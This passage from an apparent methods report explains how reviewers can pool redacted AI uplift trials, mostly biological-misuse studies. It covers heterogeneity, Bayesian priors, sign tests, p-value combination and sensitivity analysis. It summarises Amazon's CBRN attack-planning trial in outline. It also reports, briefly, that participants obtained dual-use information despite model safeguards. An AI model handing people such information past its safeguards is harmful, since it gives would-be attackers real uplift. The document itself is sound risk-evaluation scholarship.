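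In the five-trial example, suppose the first three trials used easy tasks and the last two used hard ones. The average risk ratio is then 1.35 for the easy tasks and 3.16 for the hard ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the estimated leftover variance is zero. Difficulty seems to explain all the variation between trials, but model generation would fit the data exactly as well if the last two trials also used newer models. No calculation could then show which was responsible. Separating them would require trials that paired an old model with a hard task or a new model with an easy one.

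If the moderators are redacted, a reviewer may try to guess how the trials divide. There are 15 ways to split five trials into two groups, and in the example three of them give a difference that is significant at the 5% level and leave an estimated τ² of zero. A reviewer who looks at the results first can therefore easily find a grouping that appears to explain them, then make up a matching story about the hidden tasks. Cochrane advises reviewers to specify such analyses before looking at the results and considers them of questionable value when there are very few studies.

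Some moderators are public even for heavily redacted trials, such as the model's name and whether the participants were novices or experts. Regressing on these alone can still give the wrong answer. In the example where harder tasks cancelled out the benefit of newer models, a regression on model generation would estimate an effect of zero because it leaves out task difficulty, which increased with model generation.

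Brini and Leung repeat the Cochrane Handbook's suggestion of at least ten studies for each moderator. Separating the effects of task difficulty, rubric, participants and model generation would therefore take about 40 trials that record all four. Even then, random assignment makes the groups within a trial comparable, but not the trials themselves, so a regression could show only that certain features are associated with larger effects.

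### A meta-analysis with visible tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had far more data and could see what each experiment involved. They collected 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the system's help.

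In the comparison closest to an uplift trial, people with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI system. I² was 93.8% for the first comparison and 97.7% for the second.

For the comparison with unaided people, τ² was 0.40, so τ was 0.63. If the average effect is 0.64, about 95% of the true effects would lie between −0.60 and 1.88 standard deviations. The average is therefore a poor predictor of what AI help would do in any particular case.

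The type of task explained some of the variation. Compared with the better of human or AI alone, combinations scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 higher on creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended. The gain for creation tasks was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two types was. The gain over unaided people did not clearly differ between the two types, but it did differ by material, at 0.84 on tasks involving images and 0.41 on tasks involving text.

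People also gained more from AI help when the system alone was better than they were (0.74 standard deviations) than when they were better alone (0.40). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and a colleague that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI system scored 73%, and people with its help scored 69%. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the system again scored 73%, and people with its help scored 90%. AI help raised accuracy more on the reviews (14 points, against 9 on the birds), but people with AI help outperformed the system alone only on the birds.

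A reader given only the gains of 14 and 9 points, without the tasks or the separate scores, could see that the effects differed but not why. The researchers' analysis depended on reading what people did in every experiment and coding features such as the type of task, the form of the answer, the type of AI and who took part. They also needed standard deviations, or figures from which to calculate them. When a paper lacked these, they wrote to its authors, and they excluded the study if they got no reply. Most of the developers' redacted uplift trials would not meet this requirement.

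Heterogeneity remained even though the tasks were visible. Vaccaro and colleagues found a τ² of 0.40 for the gain over unaided people across all the experiments. It was 0.31 in those where the AI system was better alone and 0.49 in those where the human was, so knowing which was better left most of the variation in place. They acknowledge that much remains unexplained and suspect that combinations of features matter, which even 370 effects were too few to detect. Publishing every uplift task would therefore not guarantee a precise forecast for the next one.

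Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates come from experiments published before mid-2023, mostly on decision tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much current models help with open-ended work. They are more useful as a guide to which features to record and how much results might vary.

### Informative priors for τ

An informative prior for τ can supply some of the information that a few results lack. It also lets the reviewer average over many possible values of τ instead of relying on a single estimate, which *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes as frequently exactly zero when there are few studies.

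Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, give guidance for analyses with as few as two to five studies. They mostly use half-normal priors, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, which make small values of τ the most plausible and large values increasingly unlikely. The scale sets how quickly the curve falls. A scale of 0.5 gives a 95% prior probability that τ is below 0.98, and a scale of 1.0 gives the same probability that it is below 1.96. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) recommends the 0.5 prior for many analyses of log odds ratios and the 1.0 prior when very large heterogeneity seems possible.

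The table shows the results of applying both priors to the five invented trials, with a flat prior on the average effect. The results come from numerical integration, and the Bayesian intervals are credible intervals.

| Method | 95% interval for the average risk ratio | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect, τ = 0 | 1.34 to 2.69 | Same as for the average |
| Random effects, conventional | 1.20 to 2.99 | Not calculated |
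| Random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 1.00 to 3.61 | 0.53 to 6.8 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 1.14 to 3.15 | 0.70 to 5.2 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1.0 | 1.03 to 3.49 | 0.51 to 7.1 |

The estimate stays at 1.90 throughout because the trials are equally precise. The choice of prior modestly affects the interval for the average and has a larger effect on the prediction. With the 0.5 prior, the median for τ falls only from 0.34 to 0.30 once the results are included, so the width of the intervals depends heavily on the reviewer's assumption. Röver and colleagues stress that such a prior needs a transparent and convincing justification.

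In medicine, past reviews can justify the prior. In *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses*, Bartoš, Otte and colleagues (2023) derived priors from nearly half a million trial results with yes-or-no outcomes in the Cochrane database. Röver and colleagues cite another prior from the same database, for τ on the log odds ratio scale, with a median of 0.28 and a 95% upper limit of 1.16.

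Reviewers of uplift trials could borrow such a medical prior, but it would probably be too narrow. Vaccaro and colleagues' τ of 0.63 standard deviations is about 1.15 in log odds ratios, after dividing by the rough conversion factor of 0.55. Only about 5% of medical meta-analyses would be expected to have a larger τ. For comparison, Röver and colleagues cite 189 estimates of τ for standardised mean differences in psychology, with a median of 0.20 and a 95th percentile of 0.66. Vaccaro and colleagues' work is a weak basis for a prior because it is a single meta-analysis with a broad question, but it is closer to uplift research than drug trials are, and it favours a scale of 1.0 over 0.5 for log odds ratios.

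Reviewers could also collect harmless trials of AI assistance in areas such as law, medicine and software engineering and measure how much their effects vary. *The Quantification of Replicability* does something similar in genetics. When there are too few studies of a relationship between a genetic variant and a protein that regulates genes, the paper builds a prior from many comparable relationships. Geneticists know which variant and protein each study examined, so they can check which relationships are comparable, but a reviewer of redacted uplift trials can't check which harmless tasks resemble the hidden ones.

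Even the right scale for the prior can depend on redacted information. Bartoš and colleagues found that priors for log risk ratios were only about half as wide as those for log odds ratios, which would bring the 1.0 prior back to 0.5. But when successes are rare, the two ratios are almost the same, and halving the prior would understate the heterogeneity. A reviewer who doesn't know the control rates can't tell whether to halve the prior, so it is safer to report both priors.

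## When the average mixes different abilities

A large τ² shows that the effects of AI access vary between trials, but not whether the trials measured one ability under different conditions or several abilities. If they measured several, their average may not be useful. Psychologists debated the same question about psychotherapy trials in the 1970s.

### The dispute over combining unlike studies

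In *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, Smith and Glass (1977) averaged 833 effects from 375 controlled studies. The studies covered ten types of therapy and measured outcomes as different as anxiety, self-esteem and school grades. On average, people who received therapy scored 0.68 standard deviations better than people who did not.

The psychologist Hans Eysenck responded with *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness* (1978). He complained that most of the studies were badly designed and "dissimilar with respect to nearly all the vital parameters". Glass (2016), in *One Hundred Years of Research*, attributes the more famous complaint, about mixing apples and oranges, to another critic, Philip Gallo. Eysenck later made the objection more precise in *Meta-analysis and its problems* (1994), arguing that grouping different causal factors together may produce a meaningless estimate.

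Glass and his colleagues replied that whether two studies are too different to combine depends on the question. Smith and Glass imagined a senator deciding whether to fund therapy who wants to know what effect it has "on anything". Glass and Kliegl (1983), in *An Apology for Research Integration in the Study of Psychotherapy*, pointed out that a physicist finding a thin plate's centre of gravity may treat its density as uniform, while an engineer testing its strength would not. They also distinguished theoretical from practical commensurability. There may be no theory that relates anxiety to school grades, but a senator with one budget still has to weigh them against each other.

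Textbooks mostly agree with Glass. *When Does it Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis* repeats the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's answer that combining apples and oranges makes sense if the goal is a fruit salad. *Criticisms of Meta-Analysis* likewise argues that apples and oranges both help answer a question about fruit, though analysts have to remember that the two are different.

In *Looking Back at Meta-Analysis* (2022), Glass said the most common error in modern meta-analysis is combining studies in a way that hides how their results depend on their characteristics. In his example, nine experiments each compared a behavioural therapy with a talking therapy. The behavioural therapies looked better at first, but their advantage faded with time, and averaging over all the follow-up dates would have hidden this.

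### Whether redacted tasks belong to a known class

The wider class for uplift trials might be "biological misuse tasks". Smith and Glass gave four reasons why they could mix outcomes, and some apply to uplift trials better than others.

The senator's question also applies to AI uplift trials, since a government may well want to know whether AI access helps with anything dangerous. Smith and Glass also argued that all their outcomes were more or less related to well-being. The tasks in biological uplift trials are presumably all related to misuse, but some could be only weakly so. For example, a quiz about laboratory technique might mostly measure how well people look things up.

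Their third reason was that the original researchers had already judged which outcomes counted as improvement, so a reviewer could adopt those judgements, though this requires some trust. When Glass and Kliegl summarised a larger version of the psychotherapy data, the average effect was 0.95 standard deviations where the experimenters favoured the therapy they were testing and 0.66 where they favoured a rival. Good therapies may attract supporters, but the supporters may also have chosen flattering outcomes. AI developers who test their own models would usually prefer to find little uplift, and outsiders can't check their choice of tasks when the tasks are withheld.

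The remaining reason was that every effect was labeled by type of outcome, so anyone could compare the types. Redaction mostly removes this reason. The labels mattered because therapy reduced fear and anxiety by about 1 standard deviation but improved adjustment, which included staying out of hospital or prison, by only about 0.6. Smith and Glass coded 16 features of each study, with over 90% agreement between coders on a sample of 20.

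These features also helped to correct a misleading comparison. Behavioural therapies seemed to be better than other therapies by about 0.2 standard deviations, but researchers had tested them sooner after treatment and with more subjective measures. In the roughly 50 studies that tested both kinds under the same conditions, the advantage shrank to 0.07. If a reviewer of redacted trials found a similar gap between two developers' models, they could not correct for such differences without knowing how the developers' tasks and rubrics differed.

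Smith and Glass also specified their class, using a published definition of psychotherapy. They searched for every study that met the definition and reported how many they found and analysed. A critic could dispute the definition or look for missing studies. There is no comparable inventory of biological misuse tasks, so a reader can't tell how much of the class a set of redacted trials covers.

Redacted trials mostly fail Glass's own test, because a reviewer can name a wider class of tasks but has no evidence that the hidden tasks represent it. Glass and Kliegl had a milder form of this problem. They wanted to draw many more distinctions among therapies and among clients, but the original papers had not recorded the necessary details.

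### Amazon's study of four domains

If tasks within the class gave similar results, it would matter less which ones a trial used. The best evidence on this comes from Amazon's study, because it applied one protocol to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In it, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people (the group sizes in their main table add up to 531) to write attack plans for a fictional attacker. In most domains, participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had no degree in the subject.

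Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. A control group wrote plans using the internet. A treatment group wrote plans with an unreleased AI model. A crossover group wrote plans with the internet alone in a six-hour session, then revised them with the model in a four-hour session. This design gives two measures of uplift. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written from scratch with the model and without it. Revisionist uplift is the difference between the crossover group's first and revised plans.

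At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Facilitators had removed phrases that gave this away, such as references to advice from a language model. The technical experts rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or law enforcement, judged whether security forces would intervene and whether the attacker could carry out the non-scientific parts.

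Amazon defined material uplift before collecting the data. At least one metric had to improve by 10% or more of its range, the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift. Of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, only the radiological domain met this definition. Chemical plans showed some operational improvement when people revised them with the model, but no technical improvement.

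This is weaker evidence of a difference between domains than it appears. With about 45 people per group and a strict definition, a domain could easily miss the threshold even if the model helped. Gupta and colleagues tested each domain separately and did not report testing whether uplift was larger in the radiological domain than in the others.

The finding about creating and revising is more convincing. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved one and significantly worsened the other, so an average of the two could have been close to zero. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so revisionist uplift includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours of work. This extra time could explain part of the gap between the two measures, but it would not explain a decline after revision.

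Experts rated the model's instruction as equivalent to an expert's or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, yet only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The quality of a model's explanations was therefore a poor guide to how much it improved people's plans. Graders also differed when asked the same question about the same plans. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, while operational experts gave them 25%.

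A single average across the four domains could have hidden Amazon's most important result. If a model raises a metric by 12% of its range in one domain and not at all in the other three, the average gain is 3%, far below Amazon's threshold of 10%. Amazon trained its model further on the radiological problem and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when Gupta and colleagues retested it.

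In RAND's cyber trial, AI access helped novices most on the first questions of each attack chain, so an average over all the questions would combine help with getting started and help with finishing. Aguirre and colleagues also report that half the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards, and Hong's laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers. Pooling these trials would average different levels of safeguards as well as different tasks.

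### Pooling a laboratory trial with a computer-based one

The trials by Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues illustrate how pooling different abilities affects the average. The risk ratio was 0.79 for completing the main sequence of laboratory tasks in Hong's trial and 4.16 for biology tasks at a computer in Zhang's. The first row of this table uses the two ratios as published, with the DerSimonian-Laird method and the conventional interval.

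| Laboratory result pooled with 4.16 | Q | I² | τ² | Pooled ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, risk ratio 0.79 | 6.4 | 84% | 1.16 | 2.0 (0.4 to 10) |
| Main outcome, odds ratio 0.78 | 5.2 | 81% | 1.14 | 2.0 (0.4 to 10) |
| Cell culture, odds ratio 1.79 | 4.1 | 76% | 0.27 | 2.8 (1.2 to 6.4) |

The first row probably mixes a risk ratio with an odds ratio. Correcting this in the second row barely changes the result, because successes in the laboratory were so rare.

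A pooled odds ratio of 2.0 describes neither trial well. At the laboratory control rate of 6.6%, it implies that about 13% of people with AI access should have completed the main sequence, but only 5.2% did. At the control rate of about 5% in the computer-based trial, it implies a success rate of about 10%, but the actual rate was a little over 17%. (The laboratory result is imprecise enough to be compatible with a doubling of the odds, but the computer-based result is not.)

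The interval from 0.4 to 10 is also too narrow to describe the wider class, because two trials provide very little information about τ². For the second row, the Hartung-Knapp interval runs from about 0.00005 to 76,000. Cochrane recommends that method only for more than two studies, but the interval's width fairly reflects how little we can learn about a third task from two such different results.

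The third row uses cell culture instead of the main laboratory outcome. The pooled ratio rises to 2.8, and the interval no longer includes 1. The choice of laboratory outcome therefore determines whether the pooled uplift is statistically significant. Because the tasks are public, readers can see that cell culture is only one part of the main sequence and judge whether the choice was reasonable.

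If both teams had instead published only a ratio, an interval and a short description, both could have said that they gave novices leading AI models for "biology tasks relevant to misuse". A reader could see from Q that the results probably differ by more than chance (p = 0.02 in the second row), but couldn't learn why from the descriptions. The reader might suspect a flaw in one of the trials, or decide that uplift on biology tasks is unpredictable.

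Thompson (1994), in *Why sources of heterogeneity in meta-analysis should be investigated*, distinguished statistical heterogeneity, which is excess variation in the results, from clinical heterogeneity, which is differences in the patients and treatments. He warned that meta-analysis can be very misleading if reviewers don't investigate the clinical differences. When tasks are redacted, readers can still see the statistical heterogeneity but not most of what corresponds to clinical heterogeneity. Here the published descriptions suggest an obvious explanation for the gap between the results, since one team tested work with cells and DNA and the other tested answers and designs on a screen. Two trials are too few to prove that this difference caused the gap, but readers can tell that they shouldn't use 2.0 as a forecast for either kind of work.

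### Attacks that depend on the hardest step

Even an average over a well-defined class of tasks may be the wrong number for a decision about risk. An attacker usually has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, each measured only among people who completed the earlier steps.

A hypothetical attack has two easy steps and one hard step. Without AI access, people succeed at each easy step 50% of the time and at the hard step 2% of the time, so 0.5% of people complete the attack. Model X only raises the success rate on the easy steps, to 75% each, while Model Y only raises the rate on the hard step, to 12%.

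| | Average gain per step | People who complete the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No AI access | – | 0.5% |
| Model X | 16.7 points | 1.1% |
| Model Y | 3.3 points | 3.0% |

Model X's average uplift is five times Model Y's, but Model Y is much more dangerous. Risk ratios should help, since they multiply along the chain just as success rates do. Model Y's ratios are 1, 1 and 6, so it multiplies the chance of completing the attack by their product, 6.

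But inverse-variance weighting spoils this. Suppose a separate trial tests each step, with 100 people in each group. So few people succeed at the hard step that its ratio is imprecise and gets less than 2% of the weight. The pooled ratio for Model X is 1.5. For Model Y, it is 1.03 under a common-effect model and about 1.1 under a random-effects model. A reviewer who followed standard practice would conclude that Model Y provides almost no uplift.

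Someone who knew which step each trial tested could multiply the ratios instead of averaging them, or focus on the hard step. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend that cyber trials measure the bottleneck tasks where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. When tasks are redacted, a reader usually can't tell which trial tested the bottleneck, or whether any did.

In other cases the decision depends on the largest effect. If several routes lead to the same harm and an attacker can choose between them, a model that makes one route feasible is dangerous even if it doesn't help with the others. Amazon's definition of material uplift works the same way, because uplift on one metric at one stage of a plan is enough to meet it.

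Looking for the largest effect is risky because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten trials each have a standard error of 5 points and AI access has no effect in any of them, the largest estimate will average about 7.7 points. Amazon's correction for multiple comparisons and its requirement that both kinds of uplift agree reduce false alarms but make real effects easier to miss. Partial pooling would lower the highest estimates, but it works badly if the task with the largest effect is unlike the rest.

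### What a broad average can still show

Pooling can still be useful, and refusing to pool has its own problems. Officials and developers who have to decide will read several trials and form an overall impression anyway. That impression is also an average, but nobody can inspect its weights. A reader might give most weight to the latest or most alarming trial without noticing.

Smith and Glass criticised earlier reviews of psychotherapy for counting how many studies found a significant effect, a method they considered too weak to answer many important questions and biased towards large studies. Many readers would do the same with uplift trials, where it would work especially badly. Hong's laboratory trial, for example, had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If ten such trials tested a model that doubled the odds, six or seven would typically find nothing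 significant, and a reader counting results would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't help. Pooling the ten would probably reveal the effect.

A reviewer can also use a broad average to answer the senator's question, at least when the answer is yes. If the weighted average of several true effects is above zero, at least one of those effects must be above zero, however different the tasks were. So if the trials are unbiased and the reviewer has comparable effects and standard errors from them, a clearly positive fixed-effects average is evidence that AI access helps with something, even if the reviewer doesn't know what the tasks were.

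An average near zero could mean that AI access helps with nothing, or that it helps a great deal with one task and hinders others. Mixing different abilities in one average therefore weakens claims that a model is safe more than claims that it provides uplift. A developer who wanted to reassure the public with a pooled result near zero would have to show which tasks it covered, or at least that they included the hardest steps.

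## Ways to combine results that need no common scale

Even a heavily redacted report usually includes something a reviewer can use, such as a p-value or whether the AI group did better. Medical reviewers often have to work with reports this thin. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, describes what they can do when they cannot average the effects. The table lists the main options. It also includes sensitivity analysis, which does average the effects but repeats the calculation with different guesses about the missing facts.

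| Method | What it needs from each trial | Question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest plot without an average | Effect and confidence interval | What did each trial find, and how precisely? | Readers average the results by eye |
| Sign test | Direction of effect | Is there any evidence of an effect? | A tiny trial counts as much as a large one |
| Fisher's or Stouffer's method | p-value and direction | Did AI access help in at least one trial? | One extreme result can decide the answer |
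| Structured narrative | Whatever is public | What do the trials show when grouped by a stated rule? | The groups may contain unlike tasks |
| Sensitivity analysis | Effect, and plausible limits for missing facts | Which conclusions hold whatever the missing facts are? | The limits may be wrong |

Reviewers often use these methods because the trials seem too different to average. McKenzie and Brennan reply that if this is a good argument against meta-analysis, it is equally good against the alternatives. For example, a sign test that covers a laboratory task and a hacking task mixes them just as an average would.

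### Forest plots without an average

A forest plot gives each trial a row, with a dot for the estimate and a horizontal line for the confidence interval. A diamond at the bottom usually shows the pooled estimate, but a reviewer can leave it out. Trials with different effect measures need separate panels, because an odds ratio and a ratio of average scores cannot share an axis.

McKenzie and Brennan recommend ordering the rows by a feature that might explain the results rather than alphabetically. Uplift trials could be ordered by the participants' expertise or the model's release date, which are usually public. Task difficulty might explain more, but redaction often hides it.

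Of the eight trials compared earlier, only three published enough for both a dot and a line. Anthropic's three ratios would be bare dots, and a reader could easily mistake one for a precise result. When intervals are missing, McKenzie and Brennan also accept a median and range. Anthropic's ratios would have a median of 1.97 and a range of 1.73 to 2.53. These figures describe what Anthropic published, but they still depend on where each rubric's zero lies.

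An albatross plot needs only each trial's p-value, sample size and direction of effect. It plots sample size against p-value, with curves showing roughly what effect size would produce each combination. A developer could therefore withhold every score and still let readers see whether the effect was likely to be large.

### Counting directions of effect

For a sign test, the reviewer records whether each trial's result favoured AI access, ignoring its size and statistical significance. If AI access made no difference in any trial, each result would be about equally likely to favour either side. The p-value is the chance, in that case, of getting at least as many results favouring AI access as the reviewer found.

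Six of the eight trials favoured AI access. Hong's laboratory trial went slightly the other way on its main outcome. Some measures in Amazon's study improved and others worsened, so it has no single direction and isn't counted. That leaves six positive results out of seven. Seven coin tosses have 128 equally likely patterns, eight of which have six or more heads, so the one-sided p-value is 8/128, or 0.0625.

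This p-value depends heavily on how the reviewer classifies one trial. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) suggests that a study with several related outcomes be given the direction that at least 70% of them share. Four of Hong's five tasks favoured AI access, so the trial counts as positive under this rule. All seven trials are then positive, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

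The sign test also assumes that the trials are independent. Three of the six positive results come from Anthropic, which may have reused tasks or graders. Counting those three as one result leaves four positives out of five and a p-value of 0.19. Hilton Boon and Thomson advise against using the test if publication bias is suspected. It should be suspected here, because Meta ran a trial and never published the result. If that result were negative, including it would make the count six positives out of eight and the p-value 0.14.

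With so few trials, the test will often miss a real effect. The p-value falls below 0.05 with seven trials only if all seven are positive. If AI access helped a little in every trial, so that each had a 75% chance of a positive result, all seven would be positive only 13% of the time.

Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, objects that the test treats every trial as having the same chance of a positive result, although that chance depends on the trial's size and true effect. He imagines 12 trials of a treatment that truly helps in ten of them and harms in two. Each of the ten has only a 55% chance of a positive result because the benefits are hard to detect, and each of the other two has a 5% chance because the harms are obvious. A two-sided sign test is five times as likely to conclude that the treatment does harm as that it helps. He considers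 the two-sided version unsuitable and would use the one-sided version only with great caution.

For the same reason, six positives out of seven does not mean that AI access helps with about 86% of dangerous tasks.

### Combining p-values

A p-value carries more information than the direction of a result alone. Reviewers first make every p-value one-sided, so that a small value always means evidence that AI access helped. To convert a two-sided value, they halve it if the result favoured AI access, and otherwise subtract half of it from one. They have to check whether each report gives one-sided or two-sided values. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, so halving their 0.059 for cell culture would wrongly make it significant.

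Fisher's method then calculates

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of trials. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score (a p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.64) and calculates

Z = Σ zᵢ / √k

which it compares with a standard normal distribution. The first two rows of the table are invented. The last two use the three best-documented uplift trials, with p-values calculated from Zhang's interval and the Los Alamos success counts.

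| One-sided p-values | Fisher's combined p | Stouffer's combined p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 0.0008, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Zhang 0.000000003, Los Alamos 0.50, Hong 0.759 | 0.0000003 | 0.002 |
| Los Alamos 0.50, Hong 0.759 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

For the first row, X² is −8 × ln 0.10, or 18.4, with 8 degrees of freedom. The p-values in the second row have the same product, so Fisher's method gives the same answer, although the first row suggests weak help in every trial and the second suggests strong help in one. In the third row, both methods give a very small p-value only because of Zhang's trial, without which there is no evidence of uplift.

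A small combined p-value therefore shows only that AI access helped in at least one trial, not how much it helped or whether it would help with another task. A very large trial with a trivial effect could produce the same p-value as a small trial with a large effect.

A large combined p-value is not good evidence of safety either. McKenzie and Brennan warn against taking it to mean that there was no effect when the trials are few and small. They contradict this in a worked example, where they say that a combined p-value of 0.314 from three trials "suggested there was no effect".

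Statisticians disagree about which method to prefer. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), Rosenthal found that Stouffer's method worked in the widest range of conditions, while Hedges and Olkin leaned towards Fisher's when the reviewer has no particular alternative hypothesis in mind. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) explains that every reasonable method is best for detecting some pattern of effects. Fisher's method is most sensitive to the smallest p-values, so it suits a reviewer who is worried about one dangerous task. Stouffer's is better at detecting a modest effect spread over many tasks. The reviewer should choose before seeing the results, because the choice can determine whether the combined result is significant, as it does in the second row of the table.

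Stouffer's method fails when a task is so hard that nobody in the AI group succeeds. The usual exact test then gives a one-sided p-value of 1, which corresponds to a z-score of minus infinity. As *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) points out, this makes the combined p-value exactly 1, whatever the other trials found. A single impossible task would therefore outweigh even Zhang's result. Under Fisher's method, a p-value of 1 weakens the combined evidence only slightly.

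Redacted reports often say "significant" or "not significant" without giving a p-value. For a significant result, McKenzie and Brennan suggest using the significance threshold as the p-value, which is cautious. Non-significant results have no similar substitute, and leaving those trials out will make the evidence for uplift look stronger than it is.

### Counting significant results

Smith and Glass criticised reviews of psychotherapy for counting significant results, but the method is still tempting. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) comes close to using it when it cites the non-significant results of the 2024 OpenAI and RAND trials as limited evidence of substantial uplift. Both groups in the OpenAI trial did somewhat better with GPT-4, though, and neither trial was large.

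McKenzie and Brennan call this kind of counting unacceptable because it treats underpowered trials as evidence against an effect. None of the results in the first row of the table above is significant, yet both methods find evidence of uplift.

Adding trials can make the problem worse. If AI doubled the odds and every trial had the same 36% chance as Hong's of detecting that, a reader who believed in uplift only if most trials were significant would reach the right conclusion about 11% of the time with ten trials and less than 2% with fifty.

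A non-significant result can support a reassuring conclusion if its confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would cause concern. Hong's p-value of 0.759 for the main outcome doesn't show how large an effect remains possible. The confidence interval has an upper limit of 2.62, so it rules out a fivefold increase on that workflow but not a doubling.

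### Structured narrative under SWiM

A reviewer can also describe the trials in words. By one estimate, about a third of reviews of health interventions contain no meta-analysis, and in many of these the reviewers write only that they used "narrative synthesis", without explaining how they reached their conclusions. In response, Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) used three rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting to develop a reporting guideline, published as *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*.

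SWiM has nine items. Reviewers should explain:

- how they grouped the studies
- which common metric they used
- how they combined the results
- why some studies got more weight in the conclusions
- how they looked for reasons why results differed
- how certain the findings are
- how they presented the data
- what they found, and which studies contributed
- what the limitations are

Some of these items would be easy to follow with redacted trials. A reviewer could state in advance that the registered main outcome takes priority, which would settle whether to use Hong's main outcome or cell culture. Under the guideline, conclusions should also match the question the method answers. After combining p-values, for example, a reviewer should write that AI access helped in at least one trial, not that AI access helps people plan attacks.

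The first item, explaining why studies are grouped together, is the hardest to meet. If a reviewer groups three trials because each developer called its task "biological planning", the only reason they can truthfully give is that the labels match. Certainty is also difficult to judge, because it depends partly on how directly the tasks address the question. SWiM would require a reviewer to report these gaps, but a review could comply with all nine items and still group tasks that have little in common.

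### Sensitivity analysis over the missing facts

If a report gives an effect but omits facts needed to pool it, the reviewer can try a range of values for those facts. The reviewer lists the unknowns, sets plausible limits for each, and recalculates the pooled result for every combination.

In their 2026 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio of performance with and without AI access as comparable across tasks and scoring systems. It isn't when the rubrics have different zeros, but a reviewer can calculate it for every plausible zero. Suppose three invented trials report the following:

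- Trial C had 100 people in each group and an odds ratio of 3, but the developer withheld the control rate.
- Trial D had average scores of 0.50 with AI access and 0.30 without it, each with a standard error of 0.03, but the rubric is secret.
- Trial E reports that 30 of 100 people succeeded with AI access and 20 of 100 without it, a ratio of 1.5.

For trial C, control rates from 5% to 60% seem plausible, since Hong's rates were 6.6% for the main outcome and 55.3% for cell culture. For trial D, the reviewer supposes that everyone earned between 0 and 0.15 automatically. The trials may also share graders or participants, so the correlation between each pair of results could be from 0 to 0.5. The table averages the logarithms of the three trials' ratios with equal weights.

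| Control rate in C | Automatic points in D | Pooled ratio | 95% interval, correlation 0 | 95% interval, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.51 | 1.24 to 1.82 | 1.17 to 1.94 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 1.68 | 1.34 to 2.11 | 1.24 to 2.29 |
| 5% | 0 | 1.90 | 1.30 to 2.76 | 1.17 to 3.07 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 2.12 | 1.43 to 3.15 | 1.25 to 3.60 |

The reviewer should report the whole range, with pooled ratios from 1.51 to 2.12 and intervals reaching from 1.17 to 3.60. A conclusion is safe if it holds across that range. Every interval lies between 1 and 5, so the reviewer can say that AI access helped on average in these trials and that the average improvement was less than fivefold.

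But the pooled range doesn't show whether AI access doubled performance, so it wouldn't help an official whose decision depended on that. If trial C's control rate was 60% and trial D gave no automatic points, both intervals are entirely below 2. If trial C's control rate was instead 5%, the data are compatible with more than a doubling, or with much less.

Redaction tends to affect conclusions about direction less than conclusions about size. A hidden control rate or rubric zero can change how large a trial's uplift looks, almost without limit, but it cannot turn a gain into a loss. If 0.29 of the control group's 0.30 in trial D were automatic, for example, that trial's ratio would be 21. A reviewer who could not rule this out would have no useful upper limit on the pooled ratio.

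The result also depends on who sets the limits. A developer could make a reassuring conclusion look robust by assuming a narrow range, so reviewers should publish their limits and preferably set them before seeing the effects. Brini and Leung recommend planning in advance to repeat a meta-analysis without the trials at high risk of bias. Reviewers of uplift trials could also plan to repeat theirs without the most heavily redacted trials.

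Some unknowns have no sensible range of values to try. A reviewer can try control rates from 5% to 60%, but has no equivalent scale for whether a hidden task resembles a real attack.

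## What could be shared so that pooling becomes possible

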